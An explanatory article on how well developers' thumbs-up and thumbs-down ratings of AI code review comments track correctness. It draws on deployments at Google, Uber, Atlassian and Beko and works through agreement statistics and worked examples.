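# Developer thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a measure of correctness in AI code review

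## How developers rate AI review comments

In code review, someone other than the author reads a code change before it joins the shared codebase. The author submits the change as a pull request, reviewers comment on particular lines, and the author replies or edits the code until someone approves the merge. Many companies now also use an AI reviewer, a system built on a language model that reads the pull request and posts comments. Copilot accounts for more than one in five code reviews on GitHub and averages about 5.1 comments per review, according to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* (2026).

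Some AI review comments are wrong. A common way to estimate how many is to put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside each comment and track the share of thumbs up.

### From posting to rating

When an AI reviewer flags a loop that might never end, the developer who wrote the code reads the comment, and perhaps a human reviewer does too. Either may click thumbs-up or thumbs-down or write a reply, and the developer may change the code. Quite often nobody does anything. A developer can respond to a comment in several of these ways, and each of the usual metrics captures only some of them.

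| Metric | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | Comments with a positive rating | All rated comments |
| Feedback rate | Comments with any rating | All posted comments |
| Resolution rate | Comments that a later code change seems to address | All posted comments |
| Reply sentiment | Replies classed as positive or negative | All replies |

If the author fixes the loop and merges without clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the comment raises the resolution rate, lowers the feedback rate and doesn't change the approval rate. A reply of "good catch" without a click doesn't change the approval rate either.

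The metrics can differ widely for the same set of comments. In a hypothetical example, developers rate 100 of 1,000 posted comments and give 80 of them a thumbs up, while code changes address 400 of the 1,000. The feedback rate is 10%, the approval rate 80% and the resolution rate 40%. The approval rate is based only on the 100 rated comments and gives no information about the other 900.

Companies name their metrics differently, so a chart's label may not make clear what it counts. In *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review*, Vijayvergiya, Lamblin and colleagues (2024) call Google's approval rate the "useful ratio". Anthropic's *Code Review* documentation describes a dashboard where "Feedback" is the number of comments that developers resolved by fixing the issue, which doesn't include thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

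### Correct comments and useful comments

A comment is correct if its claim about the code is true, whether or not anyone wants to act on it, and useful if the developer is glad to have received it. Comments are usually both or neither, but some are correct without being useful, and others are useful without being correct. These invented snippets illustrate all four combinations.

```python
response = get(url)
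while response.status == 429:      # too many requests
    time.sleep(1)
    response = get(url)
```

An AI reviewer points out that a loop has no retry limit and will run forever if the server keeps returning 429. The comment is correct, and it is useful because it leads the author to add a limit. GitHub shows a Copilot comment much like this one.

```python
# Retry three times before giving up
```

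Developers may not want an AI review comment even when it is correct. Vijayvergiya and colleagues describe a comment that asks for a full stop at the end of a sentence, as the style guide requires. They say it is technically correct but may have "net negative value", because the code's author has to go back to the editor to type one character.

```python
if not timeout:
    timeout = 30
```

An AI review comment can be incorrect but still useful. Suppose the AI reviewer warns that a line setting a default timeout of 30 seconds raises an error when `timeout` is `None`. It doesn't, because Python treats `None` as false and the line sets the value to 30. But on rereading the line, the code's author notices that a caller who passes 0, meaning "don't wait", also gets 30 seconds. *RovoDev Code Reviewer* (Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues, 2026) quotes an Atlassian engineer's response to a similar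 comment: "Good suggestion. Incorrect. But highlighted something worth commenting in the code itself."

```cpp
std::vector<std::pair<int, std::string>> rows;
rows.emplace_back(7, "seven");
```

Here the AI reviewer recommends `push_back` with the same two arguments. `push_back` takes one finished element, so the suggested line would not compile, and the comment is neither correct nor useful. Google's system systematically made this kind of mistake. It had learned a guideline that prefers `push_back` to `emplace_back` where both do the same job, but it also applied the guideline where `emplace_back` was the right choice.

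A developer who clicks thumbs down on both the full stop comment, which is true, and the `push_back` advice, which is false, leaves two identical records. Adams (2026) found in *Automated Code Review* that the most common failure of early AI reviews at HubSpot was unhelpful feedback, ahead of incorrect feedback. The approval rate of a tool like that can change a lot while its accuracy stays the same.

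### Precision and recall

Two standard measures of an AI reviewer's accuracy are precision, the share of its comments that are correct, and recall, the share of the real problems in the code that it flags.

In another invented example, a batch of pull requests contains 40 bugs. The AI reviewer posts 30 comments, of which 24 are correct, each about a different bug. Precision is 24/30, or 80%, and recall is 24/40, or 60%. The reviewer posts no comment about the other 16 bugs, so developers have nothing to rate for them. Even if developers rated every comment correctly, the approval rate would be 80% regardless of how many bugs the reviewer missed.

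The problem gets worse if the team tries to raise the approval rate. Suppose it shows developers only the model's 10 highest-confidence comments, and 9 of them are correct. The approval rate rises to 90%, so the ratings show only an improvement, even though recall drops to 9/40, or 22.5%, and the number of missed bugs rises from 16 to 31.

Google's team faced the same trade-off when it launched its AI reviewer, AutoCommenter. It set a high confidence threshold of 0.98 to protect developers' trust. The team then checked a sample of several hundred predictions by hand and found that around 80% of those below the threshold were correct. Developers could not rate the predictions below the threshold because they never saw them.

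Measuring recall requires code whose problems somebody has already listed. Roy Choudhary, Mahajan and Bond (2025), in *uReview*, describe such a benchmark at Uber, a curated set of commits with human-labelled issues. Comments from past human reviews take less work to collect, but Vijayvergiya and colleagues warn that they are an incomplete list. A reviewer may mention a repeated problem once and expect the author to fix it throughout, may not know the rule, or may choose to look only at the changed lines. An AI comment that matches none of the human comments can therefore still be right, which makes both precision and recall noisy.

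### The rating controls at Google, Uber and Atlassian

Google's code review system puts thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on every comment from an automated tool, and both authors and reviewers can click them. Reviewers also see a third button, "Please fix". Clicking it creates a new comment telling the author to deal with the issue before merging. The useful ratio counts a comment with either a thumbs up or a "Please fix" as positive:

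useful ratio = (comments with thumbs up or "Please fix") / (all comments with feedback)

Unlike a thumbs up, "Please fix" gives reviewers who want a change made a reason to click it even if they have no interest in rating the tool. No negative button has a comparable use. In an invented example, if 30 comments received a thumbs up, 40 a "Please fix" and 20 a thumbs down, with no overlap, the useful ratio would be 70/90, or 78%, while the thumbs alone would give 30/50, or 60%. This difference matters when comparing Google's figure with a thumbs-only figure from elsewhere.

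Uber attaches "Useful" and "Not Useful" links to each AI review comment, and developers can add a note. In August 2025, Roy Choudhary and colleagues reported that engineers who interact with the tool mark 75% of its comments as useful. The researchers use "false positive" for both wrong comments and valid ones that don't matter in context, such as a performance warning on code where speed is irrelevant. Developers can mark either kind "Not Useful". Uber stores each rating with the comment's category, its confidence score and the component that generated it, so the company can see which kinds of comment developers dislike.

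Atlassian asks engineers to rate each comment with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down in Bitbucket, its code hosting product. Engineers rarely left ratings, so Tantithamthavorn and colleagues added a way to send written feedback and say whether the team could contact them. They then sorted the responses into themes by hand. Engineers gave reasons in their written feedback. One complained that the AI reviewer had mistaken JavaScript for PHP.

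The wording of rating requests varies slightly between tools, but none is limited to whether the comment is true. Anthropic attaches both thumbs to each comment in advance and tells developers to click up if the finding was useful and down if it was "wrong or noisy", so a thumbs-down can mean either complaint. HubSpot adds a footer inviting a thumb or a reply.

### Origins in static analysis

The buttons are older than AI reviewers. They come from static analysis, in which a program searches code for known patterns of error without running it. Google built a platform for such tools called Tricorder, and Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues (2015), in *Tricorder*, set out the scheme. Each warning in a code review carried a "Not useful" link, and reviewers could also click "Please fix". Where the tool offered a repair, the author could click "Apply fix". The team scored each analyzer by its not-useful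 rate:

not-useful rate = Not useful / (Not useful + Please fix + Apply fix)

At 10% an analyzer went on probation and its writer had to show progress. Above 25% the team might switch it off.

The team deliberately chose the developer's opinion as its standard. It defined an "effective false positive" as any report on which the user chooses not to act, even if the report is accurate. That is a sensible rule for deciding which warnings to keep showing to busy people, but it doesn't measure whether a warning is correct. Sadowski and colleagues called clicks an imperfect measure even of quality, because developers often fixed a problem before a reviewer could click "Please fix", ignored warnings they didn't intend to act on, and sometimes hit "Not useful" by accident.

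*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018) gives an example of developers rating correct warnings "Not useful". A check warned programmers who passed too many arguments to a text-formatting function. The function accepted only the placeholder `%s`, while similar functions accept many others. About once a week, the team received a "Not useful" report claiming that the warning was mistaken, but it was correct every time. The reports stopped after the team reworded the message to say that only `%s` works.

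Amazon CodeGuru Reviewer, described in the AWS help page *Step 4*, falls between older static-analysis tools and language-model reviewers. It combines program analysis with machine learning, and developers rate its recommendations as helpful or not with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. AWS closed it to new repositories in November 2025. A developer's click on a static-analysis warning can be traced to a particular check, which somebody can repair. Free-form AI comments have no such check behind them, so a team has to sort them into categories first, as Uber does with a classifier.

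### How often developers click

Few companies publish a feedback rate, but two more sources provide relevant data. *Building uReview*, a conference talk by Bond and Ketkar (2026), gives newer figures for Uber. In *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) counted developers' replies to CodeRabbit, a commercial AI reviewer, in 239 public GitHub projects.

| Deployment | Date | Feedback counted | Feedback rate | Comment volume |
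|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, code review (Vijayvergiya and colleagues) | 2024 paper | Thumbs and "Please fix" | About 10% | Undisclosed |
| Google, code editor (Vijayvergiya and colleagues) | 2024 paper | Thumbs | About 2% | Undisclosed |
| Uber (Bond and Ketkar) | 2026 talk | "Some feedback", possibly including replies | About 10% | About 25,000 a week |
| Atlassian (Tantithamthavorn and colleagues) | June 2024 to June 2025 | Thumbs | "Rarely clicked", no figure | Over 54,000 in 12 months, or about 1,000 a week |
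| CodeRabbit on GitHub (Lin and colleagues) | September 2023 to September 2025 | Written replies only | About 9% | 332,693 in total, or about 3,100 a week |

The three figures near 10% are less comparable than they seem. Uber's team also classifies the sentiment of written replies, and the talk doesn't separate those from clicks. The CodeRabbit figure doesn't include thumbs ratings, and it is probably an overestimate because Lin and colleagues kept only projects with more than 20 pull requests in which someone addressed the tool by name. Uber's talk also reports that 4% of pull requests get some negative feedback, but that figure can't be combined with the 10% to give an approval rate, because the 10% is a share of comments.

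Google's editor figure is the most informative about unrated comments. The editor underlines a passage, and the developer hovers over it to read the comment. Developers hovered over roughly half of the underlined passages and rated 2%. If everyone who rated a comment had opened it first, about one in 25 opened comments got a rating. Overlooked comments therefore don't explain most of the missing ratings.

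Even a low feedback rate can produce a lot of data. At Uber's volume, a 10% rate gives about 2,500 comments with feedback every week, without paying anyone to label them. Adams says HubSpot chose emoji reactions because they take little effort. The reactions let HubSpot drop cumbersome surveys and now inform its choice of models. GitHub also uses ratings to choose models, and accepted one that made reviews 16% slower because positive feedback improved by 6%.

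The ratings also come from people who know the code. An outside judge may need an hour to learn that a slow function runs only once a month, which the code's author already knows. Ratings also keep arriving after launch, while a benchmark doesn't change. In 2014, a Tricorder analyzer that checks Java documentation developed a bug, and "Not useful" clicks on it rose sharply in week 24. The analyzer's developer found the cause from the click logs and the attached bug reports, and released the final fix in week 33.

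## Checking ratings against independent judgements

Companies publish developers' reactions as a sign that their AI reviewers work well. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) reports more than 80% positive reactions to OpenAI's internal reviewer. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the company's engineers mark less than 1% of its reviewer's findings incorrect. The Anthropic figure depends on how many findings engineers rate. For example, if engineers rated 100 of 1,000 findings and marked 9 incorrect, that would be 0.9% of all findings but 9% of the rated ones.

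To learn how many comments are correct, a team needs judgements made without looking at the developers' ratings. It can then count how often these judgements, called reference labels, match the ratings. Studies at Google, Atlassian and Beko each partly do this. Google used human raters, while researchers working with the other two companies used language models.

### Google's blind re-rating

In early 2023 AutoCommenter's approval rate had levelled off at about 54%, short of the 80% the team wanted before a wider launch. In April, Vijayvergiya and colleagues took about 370 comments that developers had already rated and asked 15 developers from partner teams to rate them again. The raters saw each comment, the coding guideline it linked to and the surrounding code, but not the original rating. They found 60% of the comments useful, compared with 54% in the original ratings.

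The researchers told the raters to focus on correctness, but also to consider whether they would act on the comment if the code were theirs. A rater could therefore reject a correct comment because the problem wasn't worth fixing. The 60% is thus a second measure of usefulness, from people with no stake in the change, and the share of correct comments was probably higher than 60%.

Five kinds of unhelpful comment recurred. Some comments linked to guidelines that covered too much, so a code author could struggle to work out which rule applied. One link led to a section with several rules about the Python linter (a program that checks style), and another to a full page of dense text on documenting C++ functions. Other comments had poor summaries. AutoCommenter took these automatically from the guideline documents, and they were sometimes missing or didn't explain how the rule related to the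 code. A third group concerned rules that developers dispute, such as avoiding configuration flags in library code. Some libraries are designed to be configured with flags, and reviewers don't enforce the rule on old code. The other two groups were the mistaken `push_back` advice and the missing full stops described earlier.

Only the `push_back` group clearly consists of false claims. Raters often didn't see how a guideline applied to the code, even when the code broke the guideline. If the team had treated the other 40% as an error rate, it would have looked for mistakes in the model, but part of the remedy was better writing, and Google rewrote the summaries for its most frequently posted guidelines.

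### Matching totals and matching labels

The two totals, 54% and 60%, are close, but they don't show that developers and raters approved of the same comments. Suppose the sample was exactly 370. Developers then approved of about 200 comments and raters of about 222. These totals fit very different amounts of overlap:

| Overlap | Useful to both | Not useful to both | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
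| As large as possible | 200 | 148 | 94% |
| What chance would produce | 120 | 68 | 51% |
| As small as possible | 52 | 0 | 14% |

In the first row, raters approved of everything the developers approved of, plus 22 more. In the last row, they approved of all 170 comments that developers had rejected, and of only 52 that developers had liked. For any two approval rates p and q, the limits are:

lowest agreement = |p + q − 1|

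highest agreement = 1 − |p − q|

Vijayvergiya and colleagues published the totals but not the overlap, so agreement between the ratings and the independent judgements could be anywhere from 14% to 94%. This may not matter much for a weekly approval rate, because errors in opposite directions cancel, but it matters a great deal to anyone who treats a single thumbs-down as proof that a comment was wrong.

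### Agreement, base rate and correlation

Even comment-by-comment agreement rates can be misleading. If developers approve of 70 out of 100 comments, a program that labels every comment "useful" agrees with them 70% of the time. This 70% is the base rate, the share of comments with the more common label. A judge that scores below it agrees with developers less often than the program does.

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) corrects for this by using all four combinations of two yes-or-no labels. True positives (TP) are comments that both the judge and the developer label useful, and true negatives (TN) are comments that neither labels useful. False positives (FP) are comments that only the judge labels useful, and false negatives (FN) are comments that only the developer labels useful.

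MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The MCC is 1 if the labels always match, 0 if they match no more often than expected by chance, and −1 if they are always opposite. In the same invented batch, a second program labels 50 of the 70 approved comments and 10 of the 30 rejected ones as useful. Its agreement is (50 + 20)/100, again 70%, and its MCC is (50 × 20 − 10 × 20)/√(60 × 70 × 30 × 40), or about 0.36. For the program that labels every comment "useful", the denominator is zero, and the MCC is set to 0 by convention.

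### Thumbs and groundedness at Atlassian

Tantithamthavorn, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HalluJudge*, compared developers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with the verdicts of language models. HalluJudge is a set of prompts used to have a model judge whether a code change supports the claims in a review comment. A comment is classed as grounded if the change supports every claim, and as a hallucination otherwise. In one example, a change makes the program fetch a user's record asynchronously, and the AI reviewer warns of SQL injection, an attack through database queries, although the change touches no database query.

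The researchers collected 2,000 comments that Atlassian's AI reviewer had posted over three months. Developers had rated 557 of them and given 370 a thumbs up, which is 66.4% (the paper prints 65%). Two models, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1, then judged the rated comments using four prompts each: a direct question, the same question with five scored examples, a list of checking steps, and a "tree of thought" that has the model build the case for and against the comment before deciding.

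Developers gave a thumbs up to 66.4% of all the rated comments and to 67–72% of those the models judged grounded, depending on the model and prompt. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues describe this as good alignment with developers' preferences, but selecting the grounded comments raised the approval rate by less than 6 points at best.

It is also possible to work out the approval rate of the comments judged ungrounded, which the paper doesn't print. For the direct question put to Gemini 3, the paper reports that the model judged 65% of the approved comments grounded, which is about 241 of 370. It also reports that 69% of the grounded comments were approved, so there were about 241/0.69, or 349, grounded comments in all. That leaves 208 ungrounded comments, of which 370 − 241 = 129 had a thumbs up, or 62%. The gap is 7 points. The same calculation works for every model and prompt:

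| Model and prompt | Thumbs up, judged grounded | Thumbs up, judged ungrounded | Difference | Agreement with thumbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3, tree of thought | 67% | 65% | 2 points | 55% |
| Gemini 3, direct | 69% | 62% | 7 points | 57% |
| Gemini 3, examples | 67% | 66% | 1 point | 54% |
| Gemini 3, checking steps | 68% | 64% | 4 points | 56% |
| GPT-5.1, tree of thought | 72% | 61% | 11 points | 55% |
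| GPT-5.1, direct | 69% | 64% | 5 points | 53% |
| GPT-5.1, checking steps | 70% | 62% | 8 points | 55% |
| GPT-5.1, examples | 69% | 64% | 5 points | 53% |

Rounding in the published figures can shift each difference by a point or two. With groups of this size, a difference of up to about 8 points could easily arise by chance even if thumbs were unrelated to groundedness, and only the 11-point result clearly exceeds that. All eight differences are positive, but they aren't independent evidence because they come from the same 557 comments. The MCC ranges from about 0.02 to 0.12. Always answering "grounded" would match the thumbs 66.4% of the time, more often than any of the judges did.

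The researchers' summary score doesn't show how well a model's judgements match developers' ratings. It averages two measures: the share of comments judged grounded that developers approved, and the share of approved comments that the model judged grounded. The best model scored 0.67. A model that called every comment grounded would score 0.664 on the first measure and 1 on the second, for an average of 0.83.

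Developers had rated 557 of the 2,000 comments, or 28%. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues call this consistent with earlier work in which "approximately 5%" of comments received explicit feedback, but 5% of 2,000 is 100. The 2,000 may have included an unusually large share of rated comments. Without knowing how the researchers picked them, readers can't assume that 66.4% is the approval rate for the whole company.

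### Two sources of error, one comparison

The weak link between thumbs and groundedness might mean that thumbs are poor evidence of correctness. Developers may click thumbs-up out of politeness or thumbs-down out of personal preference, as Tantithamthavorn and colleagues acknowledge. But the models' groundedness labels may also be wrong, or groundedness may be the wrong measure to compare ratings with. A comment can be right because of code outside the change, and a model given only the change may label it ungrounded.

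The researchers tested the judges on a separate set of 143 comments that people had labelled by hand, 111 as grounded and 32 as hallucinated. The best judge scored 0.85 for both precision and recall. These scores are probably averages of the results for grounded and hallucinated comments, because recall on the hallucinated comments alone could not produce the 0.74 reported for two of the GPT-5.1 prompts. Catching 23 of the 32 hallucinations gives 0.72, and catching 24 gives 0.75. If the averages are weighted by the size of each group, recall is the same as overall accuracy, and a judge that called all 143 comments grounded would score 0.78, which is higher than any of the four GPT-5.1 prompts.

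The model judges also classed between 36% and 50% of the production comments as ungrounded, while people found hallucinations in only 22% of the hand-labelled set. Either the production comments were worse or the models were too strict. The hand-labelled comments don't show which, because the researchers generated new comments on already-merged pull requests for that set, and no developer had rated them.

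Comparing developers' ratings with a judge's verdicts can't distinguish bad ratings from bad judging. A hypothetical batch of 1,000 comments shows why. Half of the comments are correct, and developers and the judge make their mistakes independently.

| | Judge calls correct comments grounded | Judge calls incorrect comments grounded | Correct comments get thumbs up | Incorrect comments get thumbs up |
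|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor ratings | 80% | 40% | 70% | 60% |
| Poor judge | 65% | 55% | 85% | 45% |

In the first row, the ratings barely separate correct comments from incorrect ones. In the second, they separate them fairly well, and the judge is the less reliable measure. Yet both rows produce the same data. The judge labels 600 comments grounded, and developers approve of 650 comments, including 400 of the grounded ones. Approval is 67% among grounded comments and 63% among ungrounded ones, a gap similar to those at Atlassian.

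Chance alone would give 600 × 650/1,000 = 390 comments with both labels, so the excess is 10 comments, or 1% of the batch. Under the same assumption of independent mistakes, that excess follows a simple rule:

excess share = c × (1 − c) × judge's gap × ratings' gap

Here c is the share of comments that are correct, and each gap is how much more often correct comments get the positive label than incorrect ones. The first row gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the second gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.01. A team can calculate the product of the two gaps from the data, but not either gap alone. To estimate the ratings' gap, it needs to know how often its judge is wrong on comments like the rated ones.

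### Enforced status labels at Beko

Beko, a home appliance company, requires developers to give every comment from its AI reviewer a final status before they can merge a pull request. *Understanding the Limits of Automated Evaluation for Code Review Bots in Practice* (Karakaya, Torun and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,604 of these comments, of which developers had marked 1,733 as "fixed" and 871 as "wontFix". It excludes comments that were still open or had been closed for other reasons.

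These statuses record what a developer decided to do, rather than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating. Developers must choose one before they can merge. An advantage is that the labels don't come only from people who felt like giving feedback, but a developer can choose a status without having thought about the comment.

Karakaya and colleagues treated "fixed" as useful and "wontFix" as not useful, then asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.2 to make the same distinction. Each model received the comment and the pull request's title, description and code changes. The researchers tried G-Eval, a structured scoring method, and plainer instructions, each with a yes-or-no answer and with a score from 0 to 4. Scores of 1 or more counted as useful.

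Across the 12 combinations, the models agreed with the developers' labels in 44% to 62% of cases. Always answering "useful" would have scored 66.6%. The scored version of G-Eval contained the best result, and the researchers published enough detail on it to calculate how much agreement chance would produce:

| Model | Comments called useful | Agreement expected by chance | Actual agreement | MCC |
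|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | About 77% | 59% | 59% | −0.002 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | About 91% | 64% | 62% | −0.059 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | About 69% | 56% | 57% | 0.011 |

GPT-4.1 mini had the highest agreement because it labelled the most comments useful. Its published scores imply that it labelled about 90% of the "fixed" comments useful, and about 94% of the "wontFix" comments, which developers had turned down. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was still a respectable-looking 0.76.

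Scoring from 0 to 4 gave higher agreement than a yes-or-no answer for every model and method. For GPT-5.2 under G-Eval, agreement rose from 45% to 59%. Karakaya and colleagues suggest that a graded scale handles borderline cases better. A simpler explanation is that counting every score above 0 as useful produces more "useful" labels. That alone raises agreement when two-thirds of the comments are marked "fixed".

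The researchers also interviewed a director of software engineering at Beko, who said of "wontFix" that "developers may select it very quickly" because getting the change into production often comes first. The director added that developers know about safeguards and design decisions that don't appear in the code change. A comment can therefore look valid to a model when the developer knows that another part of the system already handles the problem. The interview gives reasons to doubt both the developers' labels and the model's, but it is one manager's account and doesn't measure how many statuses are wrong.

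Deadlines probably affect thumbs ratings differently. A hurried developer at Google or Atlassian can merge without leaving a rating, so time pressure is more likely to produce a missing rating than a careless one.

A "wontFix" status does not establish that a review comment is incorrect. Karakaya and colleagues cite earlier work on the Beko data as showing that 33.4% of the AI reviewer's comments can be incorrect, misleading or not applicable, which is the same share that was marked "wontFix" in their own sample (871 of 2,604). But developers leave many valid comments unaddressed. In *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025), valid AI comments on GitHub led to code changes in only 0.9% to 19.2% of cases, depending on the tool, compared with 60% for valid human comments.

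### Reasons for rejection and the judgement of experts

Developers' written replies show what a negative response means more clearly than ratings do. Lin and colleagues examined 17,500 replies that rejected comments from CodeRabbit. They classed 58% of the rejected comments as invalid and 42% as valid but at odds with what the developer wanted, such as a request for error handling in a prototype. Even the "invalid" group includes suggestions that were redundant or outside the scope of the pull request. Only 43.3% of the rejected comments described a problem that the developer said didn't exist.

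By the developers' own account, more than half of the CodeRabbit comments they rejected in replies were not errors. If they had clicked thumbs-down instead, a team that counted every thumbs-down as an error would have misjudged those comments. Nobody checked the developers' explanations against the code, and GPT-5.1 sorted most of the replies into categories. Over the two years of the study, the share of rejected comments classed as invalid fell by about 0.3 percentage points a month, and the share classed as valid but unwanted rose by about the same amount. A negative response may therefore become weaker evidence of a mistake as an AI reviewer improves.

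*BitsAI-CR* (2025) keeps the two questions apart. It measures precision, and separately tracks how often developers change the lines that the AI reviewer flagged.

*CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) compared developers' behaviour with expert judgements of whether comments identified real issues. A model checked whether developers had acted on each comment, so this study also used a measure other than thumbs ratings. Experts then assessed 150 comments from 11 AI reviewers without seeing the model's result or the developers' responses. They judged that 91 comments (60.7%) identified real issues and 107 (71.3%) were useful. At least 16 comments were therefore rated useful but not judged to identify real issues, although some of those were partly accurate.

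AI reviewers whose comments the experts more often found accurate also tended to have more of their comments acted on by developers. The rank correlation across the 11 tools was 0.69. This is decent evidence that developers' actions can help rank tools, but it rests on only 6 to 32 comments per tool. The correlation also doesn't show how often experts and developers agreed about a particular comment. Most of the researchers work for Martian, which runs the benchmark, and two work for companies whose AI reviewers it ranks.

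Experts also make mistakes and disagree, so it is unreasonable to expect ratings to match reference labels perfectly. In *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), three expert developers separately labelled 60 comments from one AI reviewer according to whether they identified a known bug or made some other valid suggestion. Agreement between pairs of experts ranged from 0.48 to 0.75. If two experts agree on only 60% of comments, a developer who agrees with one of them on 60% may be doing as well as another expert would.

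Labellers seem to agree more when the question is narrower. The people who labelled the HalluJudge test set decided only whether the code change supported the comment. Their agreement was 0.78 to 0.84 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1. They also discussed their disagreements between rounds, which would have raised the later scores.

Pereira and colleagues also checked usefulness ratings against bugs that were known in advance. Model judges rated 78.0% of the comments from Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial AI reviewer, as useful, but the tool found only 8.1% of the known bugs.

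### When bad comment types were removed

The best evidence in favour of developer ratings comes from a follow-up to Google's re-rating study. Vijayvergiya and colleagues used the raters' answers to identify 17 guideline links whose comments developers could do little with. When they recalculated the results without those comments, the share of comments that raters found useful rose from 60% to 74%, and the share that the original developers had approved of rose from 54% to 66%.

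The rise among raters was expected, because the links were identified from their answers, but the rise among developers was not guaranteed, because the raters hadn't seen the developers' feedback. Developers had also disliked the kinds of comment that the raters disliked.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how closely developers and raters agreed about the removed comments. If we assume these comments made up a quarter of the sample, the developers' approval rate for them was (54 − 0.75 × 66)/0.25, or 18%, and the raters' was (60 − 0.75 × 74)/0.25, also 18%. The two rates are also close under other assumed shares. They would be 6% for developers and 4% for raters if the removed comments made up 20% of the sample, and 36% and 39% if they made up 40%.

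This also narrows the earlier range for agreement on single comments. If a quarter of the comments were removed, agreement must have been at least 64% among those removed and at least 40% among those kept. The minimum for the whole sample therefore rises from 14% to 46% (0.25 × 64 + 0.75 × 40), while the maximum stays at 94%.

The team then suppressed five more links to similar guidelines and rewrote the summaries, and the approval rate reached its 80% target for the next stage of the launch. Individually unreliable ratings can still identify a bad category, because careless clicks and personal tastes partly cancel out over many comments. But averaging doesn't remove a mistake that most developers share, so more of the mistaken "Not useful" reports about Google's text-formatting check would only have made the check look worse.

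## Errors in individual ratings

A rating doesn't reflect correctness when a developer gives a thumbs down to a correct comment or a thumbs up to an incorrect one. Programmers made the first kind of error with Google's text-formatting warning. Some of these errors are careless clicks, but often the developer is rating something other than correctness, or doesn't know enough to tell whether the comment is correct.

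### Thumbs down on correct comments

A developer can agree with a comment but decide the fix isn't worth the effort. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 470 GitHub discussions in which developers had replied to an AI comment that nobody had marked as resolved. In 25 of them the developer put the suggestion off, and in 19 the developer called the problem an acceptable trade-off. When one AI reviewer pointed out empty bulk action buttons, the developer replied, "yup. will revisit this when i have info about the bulk endpoints." Only 67 of the discussions were about incorrect suggestions.

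Two kinds of comment can have similar approval rates even when developers reject one kind as invalid more often. In the CodeRabbit replies that Lin and colleagues studied, developers rejected 56.2% of the comments about how the code works and 56.7% of those about how easy it is to maintain, so an approval rate based on these reactions would be almost the same for both. But they rejected about 35% of the functional comments as invalid, compared with 25.1% of the maintenance comments.

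Sometimes a developer accepts the problem but rejects the proposed fix. *Understanding Developer-Analyzer Interactions in Code Reviews* (Cirisci, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes a thread in which Amazon's CodeGuru warned that a timestamp had no time zone and recommended adding one. A reviewer asked for the change if it wasn't too much work. The developer printed the time both ways to show that the system already ran on UTC, and the reviewer dropped the request. A single thumbs-up or thumbs-down can't record that the warning was accurate but the fix was unnecessary.

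Irritation can also affect ratings. The paper by Cynthia and colleagues takes its title from a developer's reply to Copilot, "No it isn't, go home copilot you're drunk". The first three words deny a claim and the rest expresses irritation, and the researchers classified the reply among comments dismissed as low-value. Irritation can also build up over time, so a developer who has just dismissed ten bad comments may read the next one less charitably. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 19% of surveyed developers reported that authors get frustrated with poor AI comments, and one interviewee expected people to ignore a bot whose first versions had been "super noisy".

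A single thumbs-up or thumbs-down covers many separate qualities of a review comment. *DeepCRCEval* (Lu, Li et al., 2024) lists nine criteria for a good comment, drawn partly from interviews with seven developers. One is accurate identification of the problem, and the others include readability, brevity and practical advice. When the researchers scored human-written comments from one public dataset out of 10, the average was 8.7 for readability but only 4.7 for how clearly the comment explained the issue. A developer could reasonably give either rating to a comment that is readable but explains the issue poorly, whether or not its claim is true.

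### Thumbs up on incorrect comments

Missing context can make a false comment look right. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, CodeRabbit warned that a web page would keep requesting results forever, and labelled the problem critical. The developer explained that the server signals when there are no more results, so the requests stop. A reviewer who knew only the web page's code would have had good reason to approve the warning.

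In *CRJudgeBench*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models detect plausible but false review comments. They took correct comments by human reviewers on GitHub and made them false by reversing a statement, changing the name of a piece of code or moving the comment to the wrong place. They also included some real comments that human reviewers had got wrong. The best general-purpose model, GLM-5.3, which could search the whole repository, accepted 226 of the 229 true comments in the test set, but also 103 of the 130 false ones. A developer who wrote the code should be better at rejecting false comments, but any rater who approves nearly everything will score well on the true ones.

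Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, ran a similar test on people. They asked 125 high-school graduates to judge a model's answers to difficult maths, physics and chemistry problems, and paid a bonus for each correct judgement. Each participant saw four correct and four incorrect answers. What came with the answer depended on the group:

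| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Incorrect answers accepted | All answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 57.3% |
| An argument that it is right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 66.0% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 64.5% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 57.3% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, an argument in favour of an answer raised acceptance of correct answers by 14 points and of incorrect answers by 4. Each figure comes from only about 100 judgements, so the 4-point rise could easily be chance. The safer reading is that the argument helped people to accept correct answers but didn't help them to reject incorrect ones. The paper's conclusion that one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them is therefore a little too strong, although overall acceptance did rise by 9 points while the share of correct answers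 stayed at half.

Participants also rated whether each explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer, which is similar to rating it "useful". They accepted 87% of the answers when they found the model's full reasoning helpful and 36% when they found it unhelpful, but their judgements were right less often when they found it helpful (56% versus 67%).

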